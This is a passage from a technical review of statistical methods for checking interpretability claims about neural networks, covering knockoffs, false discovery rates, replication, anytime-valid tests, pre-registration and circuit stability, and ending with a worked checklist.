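Suppose 50 original pairs pass, along with 14 pairs that mix an original feature with a knockoff and 4 pairs of two knockoffs. In total, 18 pairs contain a knockoff. We subtract twice the number of two-knockoff pairs, so the estimated share of false discoveries among the original pairs is (18 − 8)/50, or 20%. We subtract because two irrelevant features can form a mixed pair in two ways but a false original pair in only one, so the mixed pairs alone would count this kind of error twice.

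Chen and colleagues tested Diamond on ten simulated functions with 30 features, of which only the first ten affected the outcome. Each dataset had 20,000 samples, half of them for training, and the target error rate was 20%. Diamond kept the error rate below the target with every type of model, but it found fewer real interactions with a convolutional network, which is designed for images and does not suit this kind of data. Without the regression step, the error rate exceeded the target.

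Three alternatives also failed. Two used permutation P values, one with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and the other with the stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure. The stricter procedure is valid no matter how the tests depend on one another, so its failure suggests that the P values themselves were wrong. The third controlled the error rate for single features and accepted a pair if both features passed, so it could not distinguish two features that interact from two that matter only individually.

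The simulations are less informative about correlated features. Chen and colleagues drew every feature at random from the same uniform distribution, apparently independently of the others. They report that Diamond still worked with knockoffs that were meant to be invalid, which they made by shuffling each feature separately. If the features are independent, however, shuffled copies are valid knockoffs, so this result is weak evidence that Diamond tolerates invalid ones. Independent features also lack the correlations that cause the most trouble in genetics.

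Chen and colleagues applied Diamond to 7,809 stretches of fruit fly DNA to find interactions between proteins that control gene activity. With a standard neural network, three of the top five pairs were known physical interactions, and with a transformer all five were. The two permutation methods had none in their top five. The researchers explain some of the unconfirmed pairs as transitive, meaning that two proteins seem to interact because each interacts with a third. They acknowledge that Diamond cannot separate such pairs from direct interactions. This explanation is hard to refute, because almost any two proteins in a well-studied network could be connected in this way. For one pair, they list six possible intermediaries.

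### Why knockoffs do not transfer easily to language models

Diamond suits data in which each row is a patient or a stretch of DNA and each column is a measured quantity. The analyst can train a new model on the real columns and the knockoffs together. Nobody can retrain a language model this way on knockoffs of its learned features, because training produces those features. A researcher can train a small substitute model on the learned features, but the result describes the substitute, which may use the features differently from the language model.

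Enkhbayar (2025) applied this approach to single features in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active of the 32,768 features in an autoencoder for one layer of Pythia-70M. A simple classifier then predicted the sentiment of 4,096 film-review sentences from these features and their knockoffs. At a target rate of 10%, 129 features passed with W of at least 0.158. By the formula above, at most 11 features can have had W of −0.158 or lower, since (1 + 11)/129 is just under 0.1.

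The guarantee behind the 10% is doubtful because the knockoffs came from a normal distribution, while learned features are exactly zero on most inputs. One of the highest-scoring features was active on only 5% of the inputs, but a normally distributed copy would almost never be zero, so swapping the two would visibly change the data. Even a valid guarantee would limit only the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions, so it would not support Enkhbayar's suggestion that at most 10% of these 129 features are false. The other 383 features, which failed the test, are not necessarily noise, because some may have had effects too small to detect.

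The outcome in the knockoff test was a human sentiment label for the sentence, not the language model's output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* showed that an untrained network also contains information about sentiment, so knockoffs could select many features there too. Running the same procedure on a Pythia model with randomised weights would show how many features it selects without training.

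Testing for interactions would be harder, because the 512 features form 130,816 pairs and the whole dictionary forms 537 million, before adding knockoffs. Even a perfect knockoff procedure would accept phantom interactions, because they do help predict the outcome. For now, knockoffs are a good choice for networks trained on tabular data, but they are unproven for learned features in language models.

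### Fresh data and a second instrument

Replication in fresh data removes chance findings and gives a less exaggerated estimate of the effect. It assumes that the new data resemble the old in relevant ways, and replication of epistasis is sensitive to small differences. The same genetics review reports that a small difference between the datasets in how common a variant is can reduce the power to replicate an association from over 80% to under 20%. Resampling people from the second dataset so that combinations of genotypes are as common as in the first can greatly improve power.

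Interpretability researchers can control these frequencies directly by writing new prompts, which takes little effort. They can still learn from text they did not design. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) studied Mamba-2, a language model that is not a transformer, using passages from Wikipedia, then repeated 102 of its measurements on a broader collection of text. Thirty-two of these concerned a pattern around line breaks, which the study then reclassified as specific to the Wikipedia passages.

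New data cannot reveal a bias that both datasets share, as happened with the 2014 gene-expression study, so a second method of measurement is important. Geneticists can sequence DNA that they previously measured with a chip, or test whether two proteins physically bind. For a pair of learned features, the second method could be a separately trained autoencoder, another kind of ablation, or an edit to the prompt's wording. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations may miss the same rare concepts, so agreement between them is limited evidence. Editing the prompt is a more independent check, but it tests the whole network, not just the later layers.

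### Tests that remain valid while the researcher watches

A genome-wide search usually runs a fixed list of tests on a fixed sample. Interpretability researchers often look at the results after a few hundred prompts and then decide whether to continue. If there is no effect, someone who tests at P < 0.05 after every 100 prompts, up to 1,000, will still find one about 19% of the time. Genetic searches have a similar problem when each stage depends on the previous one. In simulations covered by the genetics review, a multi-stage method with a nominal false positive rate of 5% had an actual rate above 13% when many variants had main effects.

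Anytime-valid tests let a researcher stop collecting data whenever the evidence seems strong enough. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies them to interventions on networks, using a method based on betting. To test whether a circuit's true average score is 0.90, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that each new score will be higher. If the average really is 0.90, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever having 20 units. Reaching 20 units at any point is therefore grounds for rejecting 0.90. Repeating this for every possible average, with bets in both directions, gives a confidence interval that is valid whenever the researcher stops.

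If every score is a perfect 1 and the gambler always bets half the money, each score multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.90), or 1.05, and the money reaches 20 units after 62 scores. In Asiaee's experiments, an exact copy of a network took 64 tests to pass the 0.90 threshold, which is close to this ideal.

For the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, Asiaee copied a circuit's activations from a clean prompt into a run on a corrupted prompt and measured how much of the clean prompt's logit difference this recovered. A 13-head circuit recovered 97% on average. The betting method confirmed recovery of at least 90% after 102 prompts, while a simpler method that ignores how little the scores vary needed 1,875. A three-head circuit recovered 96% and passed the same test after 110 prompts. The test shows that both circuits recover most of the behaviour, but it doesn't establish which is the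 better explanation.

The results also depend on how the researcher intervenes on the network. Asiaee simplified a network that classifies handwritten digits, and tested the simplified versions by swapping parts of their internal state between images. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, one version matched the original network 99% of the time and passed the 90% threshold after 64 tests. With a 50% chance, the same version matched only 69% of the time, and none of the simplified versions passed. Asiaee acknowledges that the method makes an estimate reliable but doesn't show that the measure captures the right idea of mechanism.

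Researchers can also oversample interventions that are likely to fail and then weight the results to correct for this. In Asiaee's comparisons, confirming a threshold took a median of 3,800 tests when earlier failures guided the sampling, compared with 1,217 when the sampling was random.

Asiaee clips scores to between 0 and 1, which can create false interactions. If two heads each recover 0.7 of the behaviour and would together recover 1.4, clipping reduces the 1.4 to 1 and produces an interaction of −0.4. For claims about interactions, it is better to calculate the four-term contrast in logits for each prompt and to state its possible range in advance.

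Correcting for multiple tests is practical in this framework. To examine all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small with a Bonferroni correction, the gambler needs about 206,000 units for each pair instead of 20. In the ideal example above, reaching that amount takes 251 scores instead of 62, or about four times as many.

### Pre-registering a search

Pre-registration stops researchers from choosing an analysis because they like its result. It helped settle the debate about genes for depression, in a study where the team fixed its tests before seeing the data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that the problem is worse when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, because a researcher can try hundreds of versions and report one. This is its response to the objection that pre-registering such experiments is pointless because anyone can rerun them. The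 paper also acknowledges that researchers can get around pre-registration by exploring freely and then registering only the version that worked.

Preregistration is easier to get around with neural networks than in most genetic studies. A biobank can withhold part of its data, but anyone can already run experiments on GPT-2 small. A timestamp shows when researchers wrote their plan, but they may already have seen relevant results by then. One remedy is for someone else to write the final test prompts after the researchers register their plan.

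Mahale's study of 15,840 circuit analyses is an example of careful registration. Mahale fixed the decision rules, drafted an abstract for each possible outcome, and logged every deviation with its date and whether the decision came before or after seeing the result. One registered prediction, that discovered circuits would be indistinguishable from random ones, was wrong, and Mahale reported it as rejected.

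Registration did not prevent a misleading statistic in Mahale's study. Mahale had predicted that written statements about circuits would disagree at least 10 percentage points more often than the circuits' behaviour did. The overall gap was 33 points, but when circuits of the same size were compared, it was below 10 points at six of the ten sizes. Readers can see this because Mahale published the breakdown by size beside the registered result.

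Researchers can also register a grid of defensible settings together with a rule for summarising the results. Mahale proposes counting a statement about a circuit as reliable only if it accounts for at least 80% to 95% of the results across the grid, depending on how strict the reader wants to be. In the study, the most common statement accounted for 41% of the results.

This rule needs a comparison with random circuits. All the discovered circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same statement, so a company that declared only those sizes would pass with 100% agreement. But random circuits of those sizes agree with one another just as often. The rule is also easier to pass with a narrow range of settings, which is why Mahale requires a published source for every option. Even then, agreement across settings shows only that a result does not depend on the analyst's choices. The result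 could still be wrong if all the settings share a flaw.

### How stable a circuit should be

Méloux and colleagues suggest a minimum standard for calling a circuit stable: repeating the search on at least 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts should produce circuits with an average Jaccard overlap above 0.8. They call the number tentative and say the field needs to discuss it.

The circuits in their own experiments had an average overlap of 0.56, so most would probably fail. The copying circuits from the larger Pythia models would probably fail too, although they worked well on one another's prompts. Circuits can also pass just by being large, because two random selections that each contain 90% of a network's edges have an overlap of 0.82. And a search that makes the same mistake every time will score 1. The overlap is therefore worth reporting as a description, next to the overlap of random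 circuits of the same size and a test of whether the circuits can replace one another.

Méloux and colleagues note that counting all edges equally may hide a stable core. They also recommend varying the strength of the corruption instead of reporting one level, and suggest that researchers could eventually report a distribution over possible circuits. Similarly, geneticists who cannot separate two correlated variants list both as candidates. For a claimed interaction, researchers could likewise report how often the pair keeps its sign and stays near the top of the list across resamples. Repeating a search 100 times takes little compute with gradient-based methods but a lot with methods that patch every edge.

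### A worked checklist for one claim

Suppose a researcher claims that two learned features in a chat model, one for chemicals and one for the home, interact to make the model refuse a request. The researcher found the pair by screening 124,750 pairs of features on 1,000 prompts and keeping the 20 strongest for further testing (the numbers are invented).

1. *Write down the claim.* The outcome is the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure" at the start of the reply. Removing a feature means setting it to its average value on ordinary prompts. The claim covers questions about household products, and predicts a positive interaction of at least 0.3.
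2. *Register the plan.* It lists the 20 pairs, the settings to vary and the rule for success. A colleague who has not seen the results then writes 200 new prompts in varied formats.
3. *Measure all four cells on each new prompt.* The average logit difference is −2.0 with neither feature, −1.2 with chemicals only, −1.7 with home only and 0.1 with both. The interaction is 0.1 + 1.2 + 1.7 − 2.0 = 1.0.
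4. *Calculate the uncertainty across prompts.* The interaction has a standard deviation of 2.0 from prompt to prompt, so its standard error is 0.14. After a correction for 20 pairs, the confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.4. The researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance, so an ordinary interval is enough.
5. *Check the scale.* The chemicals feature raises the logit difference by 0.8 without the home feature and by 1.8 with it. The effect does not reverse, so some other scale would remove the interaction, and the report has to say that it holds in logits.
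6. *Compare with matched pairs.* The researcher measures 100 other pairs whose separate effects and activity are about as large. Their average interaction is 0.3, perhaps because of normalisation, and two of them exceed 1.0. This gives P = (1 + 2)/101, or 0.03, for the comparison.
7. *Use a second instrument.* In a separately trained autoencoder, the closest matching features have an interaction of only 0.4. The first autoencoder's features may have mixed in other concepts, so the report should give both numbers.
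8. *Vary the settings.* Three kinds of ablation, two autoencoders and two sets of prompts make 12 combinations. The interaction is positive in 11 of them, and the plan required 10.

The researcher can now report that, on questions about household products, the two features together raise the logit difference by more than the sum of their separate effects, and that the size of the excess depends on the autoencoder. The evidence does not show that the model recognises danger by combining the ideas of chemicals and home. Showing this would require a separate experiment on how the later layers use the two features.

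Testing 20 pairs on 200 prompts requires 16,000 model runs, and testing the matched pairs requires another 80,000. At the speed Butler and colleagues reported for Llama-3.1-8B, all 96,000 runs would take about 23 minutes on one processor. Writing good prompts and training a second autoencoder would take much longer.

| safeguard | what it catches | what it misses |
|---|---|---|
| **stated scale and null** | a scale chosen to produce an interaction | a wrong account of the mechanism |
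| **additive adjustment** | phantom interactions from causes that someone measured | causes missing from the data or the dictionary |
| **false discovery rate control** | chance findings in a long list | phantom interactions |
| **fresh data** | chance findings and exaggerated effects | biases that both datasets share |
| **second instrument** | faults of one autoencoder, ablation or template | faults that both instruments share |
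| **anytime-valid tests** | stopping at a lucky moment | a badly chosen measure |
| **pre-registered grid of settings** | an analysis chosen for its result | a misleading statistic in the plan |
| **stability report** | circuits that depend on the sample of prompts | a mistake that every search repeats |

### The case for judging explanations by their use

One could object that most of these safeguards are unnecessary. An explanation of a network is useful if it helps someone predict or change what the network does, and researchers can test that directly. When Butler and colleagues replaced the four interacting words in the trolley problem, GPT-4o mini's failures almost disappeared, so someone who only wanted a better prompt did not need to know the false discovery rate.

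The objection is strongest when follow-up experiments are quick. A geneticist may spend months checking one pair of genes, so a list with many false pairs wastes years of work. An interpretability researcher can check a pair by ablation in seconds, and can therefore screen with a loose threshold and use ablations to remove the false pairs. Spending weeks constructing valid knockoffs for learned features would make little sense if an afternoon of ablations could answer the question.

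But a test of usefulness also needs fresh data and a fair comparison. The trolley experiment lacked such a comparison, and editing a circuit may improve a model no more than editing other components of the same size. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) lets researchers compare components chosen from a circuit with components chosen by conventional methods. Its case studies report where circuits do better than matched baselines and where they do not.

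A method can also predict or control a network's behavior without revealing the mechanism behind it. Phantom interactions can improve predictions on new data, and patching a direction that a network ignores can still change its output. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *High-Dimensional Statistics* that statistical models can estimate well without giving valid measures of uncertainty. Someone who only wants to reduce refusals doesn't need to know the mechanism, but a claim that two features interact inside the model needs the four cells, the matched pairs and the second instrument.

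An explanation's usefulness is also hard to measure when the behaviour is rare. If a model fails once in 100,000 prompts, a researcher needs about a million prompts to see ten failures, and more to show that a change prevented them. If an explanation is supposed to rule out a failure nobody has observed, it has no track record, so the evidence for the mechanism has to be good enough by itself.
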